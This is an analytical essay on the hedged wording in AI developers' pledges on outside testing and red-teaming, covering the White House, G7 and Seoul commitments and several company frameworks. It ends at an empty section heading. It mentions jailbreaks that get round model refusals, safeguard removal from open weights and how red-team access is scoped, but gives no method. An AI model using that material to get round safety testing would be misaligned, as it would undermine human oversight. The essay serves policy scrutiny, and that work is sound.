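# Hedging and discretionary wording in AI companies' pledges on external model testing

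## What a pledge to allow outside testing says, and what it can leave open

External testing of an AI model is testing by people or organisations outside the company that built it. It includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming, in which people look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things. It also includes audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company's claims, controls or procedures are as stated, with or without testing the model. Since 2023, AI developers have promised outside testing in statements to governments, in international codes and in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models.

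Companies have practical reasons to promise outside testing, and governments have pressed for it too. A company's own staff are judging a product the company wants to sell, and they may know little about subjects such as how to grow a pathogen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company frameworks by a nonprofit that also tests models, gives the usual argument that outside scrutiny lets qualified experts check a company's safety claims independently.

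How much a promise obliges anyone to do depends on both its legal standing and its wording. A pledge is a company's own promise. The company chooses the wording and can usually change it, and breaking the pledge mostly risks the company's reputation. A code is a shared text, often written by a government or an international body, that companies choose to endorse or sign, so each company has less say over the wording. A law binds everyone within its scope, whether they agreed or not. The verbs tend to show which kind of text one is reading. In the passages that METR collected, OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if certain conditions hold, the European Union's code of practice uses "Signatories will", and California's Senate Bill 53 uses "shall write, implement, comply with". But a law can be worded more vaguely than a pledge. Senate Bill 53 obliges a large developer to comply with a framework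 that the developer writes itself, so any looseness in that framework becomes part of the legal duty.

### Six questions and a test for breach

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test its next model. Anyone who wants to know what will actually happen has to ask six things:

1. Who tests? A university group with no ties to the company is external, and so is a contractor who hopes for next year's contract.
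2. Which version of the model do they get? Developers save intermediate versions during training and keep changing a model up to its release and afterwards, so results for one version may not hold for another.
3. When do they get it, and for how long?
4. With what access? Testers might have only the public product. They might also have a version without safety filters, the company's internal records, or the model's internals.
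5. Who decides whether the duty applies at all?
6. What do the testers report, to whom, and what must the company then do about it?

Testers' level of access matters because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can look incapable of helping with them until somebody finds a prompt that gets round the refusals. METR points out that further training, better prompts and added tools can all substantially improve a model's abilities, so an evaluation may badly underestimate them without a dedicated effort to draw them out. A tester with only the public product and a few hours is poorly placed to make that effort.

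Even a clause that touches on all six questions may bind nobody. A reader can check by trying to describe a practice that would breach it. If no such practice exists, the clause leaves the developer as free as it was before. Suppose a company promised, "We will consider inviting outside experts to test our models." It could keep that promise by discussing the idea briefly and then dropping it. It would breach the promise only if it never discussed the idea, which outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Suppose instead that it promised to give two organisations with no financial stake in the company the release version for twenty working days each before launch. It would breach that promise if it gave access to only one organisation, allowed only nineteen days, or supplied an earlier version.

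A clause constrains the developer only if it forbids some possible practice. A qualifier, meaning a word or phrase that limits a promise, permits practices the clause would otherwise forbid, and the number it permits can range from hardly any to nearly all. A good way to judge a qualifier's effect is to look for the least a developer could do and still comply. That minimum doesn't show whether anyone would detect or punish a breach, and a company can test far more than its clause requires.

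### Where the room comes from

Some of the discretion in a pledge comes from its verb. Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in METR's December 2025 comparison, says that if a model has reached a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" where sharing will help the development of safe AI. A company that shares nothing can still have aimed to. The framework adds that the company "may also consider" telling other outside organisations. This is weaker than a promise to consider, because "may" makes even the considering optional, so no conduct would breach it.

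Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its version 2.2, has a strong verb and a weak one almost side by side. The company "will solicit input from external experts in relevant domains" while it develops and conducts its assessments, and it "may also solicit" such input before it makes final decisions. Asking nobody would breach the part with "will". Nothing would breach the part with "may". (Even the stronger part is about input, and an emailed opinion from someone who has never used the model is input.)

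A pledge can also use a firm verb but attach a condition that decides whether the duty ever starts. Meta's framework describes a risk assessment that involves "internal and, where appropriate, external experts", so an assessment without outsiders complies as long as none were appropriate. The 2024 Seoul commitments similarly attach "as appropriate" to outside evaluation. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which catalogues vague expressions in a different kind of company text, describes "appropriate" as a word for actions or decisions "without detailing criteria". That seems right, although a critic can still argue that outside testing was appropriate and that the company was wrong to skip it.

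OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the company's own belief the criterion for outside testing. Its clause on third-party evaluation begins "If we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", so a critic who shows that deeper testing was plainly warranted has not shown a breach. OpenAI would have to conclude that the testing was warranted and then fail to arrange it. Even then, the clause applies only "when available and feasible". No one else has a role in the clause, so OpenAI presumably also judges whether a tester is available and the work is feasible.

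Terms such as "external experts", "third parties" and "independent" are open to interpretation if a pledge doesn't define them, even though they sound specific. They could include or exclude a professor whose laboratory depends on the company's grants, a former employee who still holds its shares, or a consultancy that sells it other services. A company would breach a promise of external testing on any reading if its own employees did all the work, but the undefined wording would allow almost any other arrangement.

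Open lists, which begin with "such as", "including" or "for example", name practices without requiring them. A developer that promises to use "methods such as red-teaming" can skip red-teaming if it uses a comparable method. This is often harmless, since new methods keep appearing and a closed list would soon be out of date, but it does harm when a reader mistakes the example for a requirement.

Omissions are the hardest to notice because no word signals them. OpenAI's clause on third-party evaluation does not specify which version of a model the testers receive, how long they have it, or what access they get. Even if every condition in the clause were met, its wording would still allow OpenAI to give a tester the public product for one day, after release.

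### "Commensurate to the risks": the G7 code

Proportionality is the most respectable of these devices and probably the most troublesome for outside testing. The standard example is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which came out of talks among seven large industrial democracies and the EU. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), the page where it published the code, dates the code to 30 October 2023 and describes it as voluntary guidance. The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the code in a joint statement and promised to review and update it. Some developers also welcomed it, including Inflection AI, whose *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* gave as a reason that the code built on the commitments made at the White House that July and extended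 them beyond the United States.

The code calls on organisations to follow eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". Action 1 is to take appropriate measures to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks. These measures include "diverse internal and independent external testing", and the code mentions red-teaming only as an example of a method, after "such as". The testing should happen at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", in particular before deployment. What follows applies the six questions to this text.

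| Question | What the G7 code's wording gives |
|---|---|
| Who tests | "Independent external" measures, with no definition of either adjective |
| Which version | None named, only "several checkpoints" |
| When and for how long | Before deployment "in particular"; no duration |
| With what access | Testing in "secure environments"; nothing on what testers may use |
| Who decides whether the duty applies | Nobody named, which in practice leaves the developer |
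| What follows | Reports on significant new releases should cover evaluations and red-teaming results; mitigation should be "appropriate" |

The wording is stricter than its reputation might suggest. "Internal and independent external" joins two requirements with "and", so on a plain reading a developer that released an advanced system without any outside testing would not comply with Action 1. "In a manner that is commensurate" literally governs how an organisation acts, not whether it acts, so one can argue that it does not permit doing no testing at all. But a developer could comply by doing very little. The checkpoints apply to "this testing" as a whole, so it could cover most of them with its own staff and bring in one consultant, briefly, at one of them. It could also argue that for a low-risk model the commensurate amount of outside testing is zero, and the code does not appoint anyone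 to challenge that judgement.

Elsewhere, organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating third-party and user discovery" of flaws after release. Because this only encourages organisations to consider such discovery, and only as an example, no practice breaches it.

The deeper difficulty with "commensurate" is that someone has to estimate the risk before deciding how much testing it deserves, and outside testing is one of the main ways to estimate the risk. In an invented example, a developer pledges to bring in outside testers if it estimates at least a 5% chance that a model would give serious help to an attacker. Its own staff estimate the chance at 1%, so it brings in no testers. Outside testers would have tried harder to get round the model's refusals and estimated the chance at 20%. The developer has followed its rule, and its decision to skip the testers still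 looks sound because nobody has produced the higher estimate.

Let $d$ be the developer's estimate, $o$ the estimate outsiders would reach, and $t$ the threshold. Testers come only if $d \geq t$, so the rule keeps them out when $d < t \leq o$, which is the case where they would have changed the decision. If the developer instead says 20% where outsiders would say 1%, the testers come and the estimate falls. A rule like this therefore catches the developer's overestimates but misses its underestimates, which are the more dangerous error.

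Replacing the threshold with a sliding scale doesn't help much. Suppose the developer allows one day of outside testing for each percentage point of risk it estimates. If it estimates 1%, testers get one day instead of the twenty they would get at 20%, and one day may well be too short to find out that the estimate was wrong.

Scaling outside testing to risk is circular when the developer estimates the risk, because the testing is partly meant to check that estimate. The problem does not arise when a regulator or another outsider sets the risk level, or when an event that the developer does not have to estimate, such as a release, triggers testing. The circularity also does little damage if the developer's estimates are good, though outside testing is partly how others would find that out.

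### What research on privacy policies adds

The closest thing to an empirical catalogue of such wording comes from research on website privacy policies. Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, analysed 15 policies and built a taxonomy from the vague terms they found. Liu, Fella and Liao (2018), in *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, reprinted a list of 40 terms from the same line of work. Its four categories, with examples, are condition ("appropriate", "as needed", "as applicable"), modality ("may", "could", "possibly"), generalization ("generally", "typically") and numeric quantifier ("some", "various", "including but not limited to").

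That list already includes much of the vocabulary of testing pledges, but "aim to", "consider", "commensurate" and "independent" are missing.

Bhatia and colleagues measured the terms' relative vagueness with a paired comparison experiment, in which people chose the vaguer of two statements at a time. They used the Bradley–Terry statistical model to turn these choices into a score for each term. If terms $i$ and $j$ have scores $b_i$ and $b_j$, the modelled probability that a reader picks $i$ as the vaguer one is $e^{b_i}/(e^{b_i}+e^{b_j})$, so a term that scores one point higher than another would be picked about 73% of the time. The researchers ranked the terms, alone and in combination, and developed a theory of how added modifiers raise or lower the vagueness of a whole statement. In further surveys, they varied the wording of short scenarios and found that people were less willing to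 share their personal information when the wording was vaguer.

Vague terms are common in privacy policies. Liu and colleagues found at least one of 40 vague terms in 38.3% of the sentences in 1,010 policies. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) reports that Facebook's policy used modal words such as "may" in describing close to 45% of its information flows, and that an update to the policy did not reduce the share of vague flows.

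Readers often disagree about how vague a sentence is. Lebanoff and Liu (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, use a standard definition of a vague term as one with borderline cases, where speakers hesitate to say whether it applies. They had five people rate each of about 4,500 sentences from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague). Three or more raters agreed on the score for only 47.2% of the sentences, which the researchers considered reasonable for such a hard task. This disagreement is a reason to ask what would breach a clause rather than how vague it feels. Two other details from the paper apply directly to testing pledges. Raters often marked "third parties" as vague (183 times), and "may" sometimes grants a permission, as in "Users may post to our website." A clause saying that testers "may publish their findings" would likewise give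 them permission to publish.

*Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals*, by Bhatia and Breaux (2018), is the closest parallel for what pledges leave unsaid. They treat a statement as incomplete if it leaves obvious questions unanswered: who acts, on what information, for what purpose, under what conditions, and who receives the information. They marked 281 actions on data in 202 statements from five shopping companies' privacy policies. Of the statements about passing data on, 45% gave no condition for doing so, and of those about keeping data, nearly 32% did not say who keeps it.

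They also asked 80 people to rate, on an eight-point scale, how willing they were to share data under differently worded conditions. Compared with a baseline condition ("as part of your member profile"), "with your consent" raised willingness by 2.2 points and a legal requirement raised it by 1.8. The vague "as necessary" made no significant difference. The gap can't be attributed to vagueness alone, because consent is reassuring in itself, and one quite specific condition, that outside service providers need the data, lowered willingness by 0.9.

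These findings apply only partly to AI pledges. Vague words in a testing pledge reduce what the company owes to outsiders, rather than widening what it may do with other people's data, as they do in a privacy policy. The people surveyed were also ordinary internet users, whereas regulators and professional testers read such clauses with more suspicion.

The privacy researchers explain vague wording without assuming bad faith. Liu and colleagues report that a policy has to cover all of a company's shops, websites and apps and be true of each one, and that lawyers who cannot foresee the company's future needs fall back on general terms. *Readability and Vagueness in Privacy Policies*, a master's thesis, repeats an example from Bhatia and colleagues in which a company shares shipping addresses to fulfil orders and ZIP codes for marketing. The drafter merges the data into "address information"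 and the purposes into "as needed", then widens the wording again to allow for targeted advertising that the company might do one day. The resulting sentence is "We may share your location information."

An AI developer can write "external experts, as appropriate" for similar reasons. It may not know what kind of expert it will need for a model two years away, or whether a competent tester will be available when needed. A promise without exceptions could also delay a trivial update. OpenAI's promise to have outsiders stress-test its safeguards applies only "if high quality third-party testing is available", and very few people may be able to do that work for some specialised risks.

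## The 2023 White House commitments: "external red-teaming" by "independent experts"

The White House commitments, which the G7 code built on, are voluntary promises on AI safety. The Biden administration announced them on 21 July 2023, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first signatories. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In both 2023 rounds, the White House published a fact sheet summarising the promises for the public and a commitment document of a few pages setting them out. The fact sheets and the commitment documents describe outside testing differently.

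### The fact sheet and the commitment document

The fact sheet has the stronger wording. The July version, preserved in plain text as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), commits the companies to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". It adds that this testing "will be carried out in part by independent experts". Fortune (2023) repeated the phrase about independent experts, and the White House reused both sentences in the September fact sheet.

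In the first commitment of the White House's July 2023 document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They also commit to developing a "detailed" red-teaming regime for "all major public releases" of new models that the document covers, and this regime includes "drawing on independent domain experts".

The document only requires a company to draw on independent experts, whereas in the fact sheet they carry out testing. Asking a biologist to spend an afternoon suggesting test questions would satisfy the document's wording. "External" and "independent" also appear in separate sentences, so the external red-teamers don't have to be the independent experts. A developer could hire a contractor for the testing and ask a professor for advice. Neither text defines "independent".

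The two texts also differ on timing. The first commitment has no deadline. The July document's preamble describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and lists external testing as part of it, but the preamble comes before the list of commitments, and the September document leaves it out. The sixth commitment, on public reports, mentions adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", which implies some testing before launch, though the company's own staff could do it.

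| Question | Fact sheets | Commitment documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | "Independent experts", for part of the testing | External red-teamers, plus "independent domain experts" to draw on; no definition of either |
| Which version | No version | No version |
| When and for how long | Before release; no duration | No deadline in the commitment itself; no duration |
| With what access | Nothing | Nothing |
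| Who decides whether the duty applies | Nobody named; the wording covers all the companies' "AI systems" | Nobody named; a scope clause exempts many models |
| What follows | A public report on capabilities, limitations and risks | A public report that includes red-teaming procedures and results; no effect on release |

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September document, repeats the first commitment almost word for word but adds some qualifiers. Both documents list risks that deserve "significant attention", including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The September document calls for this attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which presumably leaves the company to judge relevance. It also adds an opening sentence under which each commitment is managed in a way "specific to the capabilities of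 each AI system", wording similar to the G7's "commensurate" but looser.

The September text also describes red-teaming as essential "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Including contractual obligations is odd because a company chooses its own contracts. If it agreed with a supplier or customer to keep outsiders away from a system, it could cite that agreement to refuse testing. Arguably, though, the phrase doesn't limit what companies promise, because it belongs to a sentence about what they "understand".

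### Which releases the scope clauses exempt

The words "major public releases" exclude models that a company uses only internally. The scope clause also exempts many public releases, and it is where the two documents differ most. The July clause covers generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. The September clause covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company".

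In both clauses, "current" could mean at the time of signing or at the time of each release. The July list of named models favours the time of signing, but nothing in the document settles it.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose there were an agreed score for overall power. At signing, the industry's best model scored 100 and belonged to a company called Leader, while the best model from its rival, Follower, scored 60. The two companies then make the following releases, in this order.

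| Release | July clause, frontier fixed at signing | July clause, frontier moves | September clause, own best fixed at signing | September clause, own best moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's new model, 80 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Leader's new model, 120 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Follower's next model, 110 | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Leader's cheaper model, 115 | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
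| Leader's specialised biology model, 40 overall | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

If the frontier in the July clause moves over time, Follower can stay behind it for years without ever being required to have a model tested externally, however capable its models become. If the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, the clause covers more releases every year, because ordinary new models eventually overtake GPT-4. The September clause covers more models than the July clause for any company behind the frontier, and the same models for the company at the front.

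The change made sense for the eight September signatories. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the seven July signatories already included most of the companies able to build frontier systems. The July clause would therefore probably have exempted most of what the September signatories released.

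Fist also noted that the July commitments excluded systems no more capable than GPT-4 and, seemingly, narrow-purpose systems. He thought voluntary promises on narrow systems would be nearly impossible to get, since many more organisations can build them. But narrow systems can be dangerous. In the same commentary, Caleb Withers mentioned researchers who had repurposed an AI drug-discovery tool and found thousands of potential chemical weapons.

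There is no agreed measure of a model's overall power, and the documents don't provide one. So if a new model is better at programming but worse at other things, its developer can decide for itself that the model isn't "overall more powerful".

### What three developers could do

Suppose that three developers each release a model that is clearly within scope, and that each also does its own internal red-teaming.

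A developer that pays contractors to spend two days on an early version of a model, months before launch, probably complies. The document doesn't exclude paid testers, set a minimum time or specify which version to test. The word "detailed" describes the whole red-teaming regime, so a thorough internal programme could make up for a thin external one. The developer does need an independent domain expert, but the document doesn't define independence, so a contractor with the right background who hopes for more work may qualify.

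Another developer gives a specialist institute a month with the version it is about to release. This is far better testing, but under the text it counts the same as the two-day exercise. If the institute found that the model gave real help with making a pathogen, the developer could launch the next day without breaching the commitment to red-teaming. It would still have to publish a report with the results of adversarial testing, although it could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

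The third developer is the most likely to be in breach. It involves no outsiders until after launch, when it offers the public a bounty for reporting flaws. The document has a separate commitment on bounties, which it presents as a way to find weaknesses that remain "even after robust red-teaming". There would be little point in having both commitments if a bounty could serve as the red-teaming. The developer could reply that experts are free to enter and that the commitment sets no deadline, but the fact sheet puts the testing before release, so that reply fails.

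The bounty commitment has the same weakness. A year after the July announcement, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the news site Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the commitment's language was very vague. He said even a bounty that excluded many problems with models would arguably comply. He described the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta as technically compliant, although they left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

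In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI soon after the July announcement, Ee and O'Brien identified the gaps that make the two-day exercise and the ignored warning possible. They noted that the commitments don't specify whether outside experts will test the model immediately before deployment or an earlier version that may change in further training. The commitments also don't explicitly say how red-teaming results would inform the decision to release. Ee and O'Brien wrote that the text doesn't require anyone to brief senior staff before they decide, though it is natural to assume that the results would matter.

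They also found that the commitments give no principles for deciding when to release open models, whose weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) anyone can download. This matters for outside testing because users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote that an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models appeared online a day after Meta released it. Outsiders who had tested only the version with safeguards would have learned little about the uncensored one.

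### Turning the promise into a yes or a no

Fist wanted the commitments paired with a way for companies to prove they had met them. The White House set up none, so researchers had to make their own. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and named the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of them.

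The researchers wrote criteria for the external red-teaming commitment, based on its sentence about a detailed regime and independent domain experts. To pass, a company had to describe a structured, organised exercise devoted solely to external red-teaming, explain what the outside team did, and separate that work from its internal red-teaming. A bug bounty did not count. Little of this is in the White House text, which contains no standard the researchers could apply.

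Eight of the 16 companies passed: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. For four of these, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, the only evidence the team gave was that they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas in August 2023.

The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), reports that 2,244 people each had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 challenges. These included getting a model to make a mathematical error or to insist that an invented mountain range was real. Some participants were skilled hackers, and 220 were community college students. Scale AI built the testing platform, and eight other organisations supplied the models.

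A pass therefore did not show that domain experts had tested a company's most advanced model. Wang and colleagues treated Command R+, Nemotron-4 340B and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the flagships of Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI, but all three came out in 2024, after the event. In addition, Stable Diffusion generates images, while the event tested language models. The commitment covers "all major public releases", but taking part in one event was enough to pass. A pass also did not show what access testers had or whether anyone acted on the results.

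Still, the scoring was not obviously too generous. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office that the event "aligns with" the companies' commitments. He described these as including "external security testing by independent experts", without the fact sheet's qualifier "in part".

Some of the eight companies that failed had reported outside testing. Salesforce reported running two external red-teaming exercises, IBM reported working with an outside company, and Inflection reported commissioning outside experts, but none described the work in enough detail for Wang and colleagues to award the point. A company could thus fail after hiring specialists if it wrote only one sentence about it, even though a company that lent a model to a public contest passed.

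Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported that the original signatories said they were testing their latest systems internally and externally before release. Three of them, Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft, failed Wang and colleagues' indicator for external red-teaming. Both accounts could be true, since Wang and colleagues scored public evidence and acknowledged that a company might have kept its promise without publishing proof. The White House text can't settle the matter because it doesn't specify how much outside testing is enough.

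Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They cite external red-teaming as an example of an action that can vary greatly in size. They think a pledge can be precise without being rigid or unreadable, because the details can go in an appendix. They also suggest that companies report what they have done for each commitment, for instance six months after signing.

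### The defence that the text was temporary

Supporters can reply that the commitments were not meant to be permanent. The July preamble calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the September fact sheet calls them a "bridge to government action". Scharre called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Several people told Transformer that voluntary promises were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in practice. In remarks reported by Miller, Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, argued that the commitments had provided much-needed information and said companies had kept their promise to publish test results with major new systems.

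The state of the science is another reason for loose wording. The commitment describes model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a detailed test procedure written in July 2023 might have been useless a year later. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a much weaker one for not specifying which version outsiders test, whether they test it before launch, and what makes them independent, since none of that depends on the science. The linguist Emily Bender suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* that the vagueness may simply reflect what the companies were willing to accept.

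The commitments are also vague about when they expire. Companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text gives no date and does not specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that a European or state law had already ended its pledge, while a critic could argue that only a federal law would. The planned executive order followed in October 2023, but a later administration rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that the rescission did not undo the commitments. A 2026 White House accord again left independence undefined.

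## The 2024 Seoul commitments: outside evaluation "as appropriate"

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the White House announcement, the governments of Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had made these voluntary commitments to the two governments. The group was wider than the White House one and included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. The main practical promise was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

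AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has a preamble and eight numbered commitments. The preamble, commitment I (on assessing risks) and commitment VIII (on how outsiders take part) mention outside testing.

The text covers only "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". As with the White House's July clause, a company that trails the leaders can argue that none of its models count. A leading company can argue the same about any model weaker than its best one. OpenAI reasoned this way in April 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini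 beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than its earlier GPT-4o.

### Commitment I, word by word

Under Commitment I, companies "will" assess the risks of their frontier models, "including before deploying" them, so a company that deployed one without any risk assessment would be in breach. The wording on outside evaluation, two sentences later, is much weaker: "They should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Examples of possible evaluators follow.

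"They" refers to risk assessments, the subject of the previous sentence, so this sentence describes what a good assessment takes into account. It doesn't make anyone responsible for arranging an outside evaluation.

"Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the commitment. Technical standards often use "should" for a recommendation and "shall" for a requirement. The Seoul text is not a technical standard, but its drafters used both "will" and "should" in the same commitment and presumably intended the difference.

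The word "consider" requires only attention. A company could read an alarming report from outside testers, release the model unchanged, and still have considered the report. The wording also applies only to "results" that already exist, so if nobody outside the company has evaluated the model, the company has no outside results to consider.

"As appropriate" has two plausible readings. It may mean that companies should consider outside results when doing so is appropriate, which lets them decide that it isn't. Or it may mean that they should give the results whatever weight is appropriate, which would at least stop them from ignoring results they already have. Neither reading obliges a company to obtain outside results. The Seoul sentence joins internal and external work with "and", as the G7 code does, but "as appropriate" makes the "and" much weaker than it is in the G7 code.

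The sentence lists independent third parties, companies' home governments, and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate" as possible evaluators. Because the list begins with "such as", a company can use someone who isn't on it. The text doesn't define "independent". Only the last item leaves a judgement to anyone but the company, since a government can decide which bodies are suitable, but the sentence doesn't let it make a company use them.

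A footnote defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's headquarters are in California, so on the plain wording its home government is the American one, not the British one. Britain co-hosted the summit and runs one of the best-known government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). The point is somewhat arguable because Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. The commitments list the signatory as "Google", while the UK government's press release announcing them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind".

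The table below starts with an invented clause that imposes a real duty, then moves step by step towards the Seoul wording.

| Wording | The least a company could do |
|---|---|
| "They will obtain an evaluation from an independent third party" | Commission one short evaluation |
| "They will consider results from external evaluations" | Read any outside results that happen to exist, and commission none |
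| "They should consider results from external evaluations" | Leave even those unread, if it has a reason |
| "They should consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" | Decide that outside results aren't appropriate for this model |

The first change, from "obtain an evaluation" to "consider results", weakens the commitment most. Deleting "as appropriate", the phrase critics usually quote, would still leave a company free to have no outside evaluation.

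The preamble is stricter. In it, the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", including "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models "for severe and novel threats", without the qualifier "as appropriate". A company that never let an outsider red-team a frontier model would struggle to reconcile that with the preamble, though it could argue that an introduction affirming existing practice adds no new duty. Even a one-day test by a few contractors would satisfy the preamble, because it doesn't specify which version outsiders test, when they test it or what access they get.

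### Commitment VIII and a company that tests nothing outside

Under commitment VIII, companies will explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their safety framework is adequate, and checking whether they follow it. Governments, academics, civil society groups and members of the public all count as outsiders here.

The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that outsiders are not involved. A company would comply fully with commitment VIII, and with the sentence on outside evaluation in commitment I, if it published this statement: "We considered whether outside evaluations were appropriate for our models and concluded that they were not. No outsiders take part in assessing our models, our framework or our adherence to it." It would only need to add its day of red-teaming to satisfy the preamble as well. A rival that gave three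 institutes a month each with its model but never disclosed this would breach commitment VIII.

Commitment VIII still has some value, because few companies would want to publish that statement. It is also firmer than Commitment VII, in which companies promise "public transparency" on how they carry out I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". That exception doesn't extend to VIII, so a company can't easily cite trade secrets to avoid discussing outsiders' involvement. But VIII has no deadline, and it refers to companies' "AI models and systems" in general, so one statement about a company's usual practice might cover every model it releases.

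Some of this looseness was deliberate. The preamble allows companies to change their approaches if they publish their reasons, and notes that the science is still developing. In a comment the UK government published with the announcement, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, also welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

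### What critics said in May 2024

By the time of the summit, critics were arguing over whether companies had kept, or even made, an earlier promise on outside testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four major developers had agreed at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their systems to testing before deployment. Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

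In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), researcher Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that the Bletchley promise existed. He suspected that the reports of it came from a summit session on safety testing that had produced no specific commitments, and he couldn't understand why the companies hadn't cleared the matter up.

He mainly objected to what companies counted as outside testing. From public information, he found only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator access before deployment. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, but only versions trained to refuse harmful requests. He wrote that Gemini 1.0 Ultra also had its safety filters on. Testers couldn't train the model further to see what it could do without its refusals.

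Google's account differs a little. According to its technical report *Gemini* (2023), the outside groups tested production-ready versions with safety training and filters on by default, but those using the programming interface could turn some filters down or off. Google wanted most of the testing done with filters on, so that testers would use the model as ordinary users do. That is a reasonable way to test a product, but Stein-Perlman wanted evaluators to have somewhat deeper access than users will get, because the evaluators' failure to draw out a dangerous ability is then stronger evidence that users will fail too. The Seoul text doesn't help decide between these approaches, because "external evaluation" covers tests of both filtered and unfiltered models.

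He also objected to treating red-teaming as a substitute for evaluation. By his rough figures, several subject experts each probe a model for about ten hours in external red-teaming, whereas in an external evaluation a specialist team runs tests that it spent about 10,000 hours developing. If he is right, the Seoul text's firmest promise of outside testing, in the preamble, is for red-teaming, the weaker of the two.

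One commenter called the Seoul wording on external evaluations soft and hoped the next summit would produce something stronger. Another reported that someone at one of the companies had said external evaluators were very slow and the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. A company that believes this can sincerely conclude that outside evaluation isn't "appropriate".

These complaints are about practice in the spring of 2024, which has since changed. By 2025, Google's outside testers could turn off safety filters, but only to the extent that any user of its developer site could.

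### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

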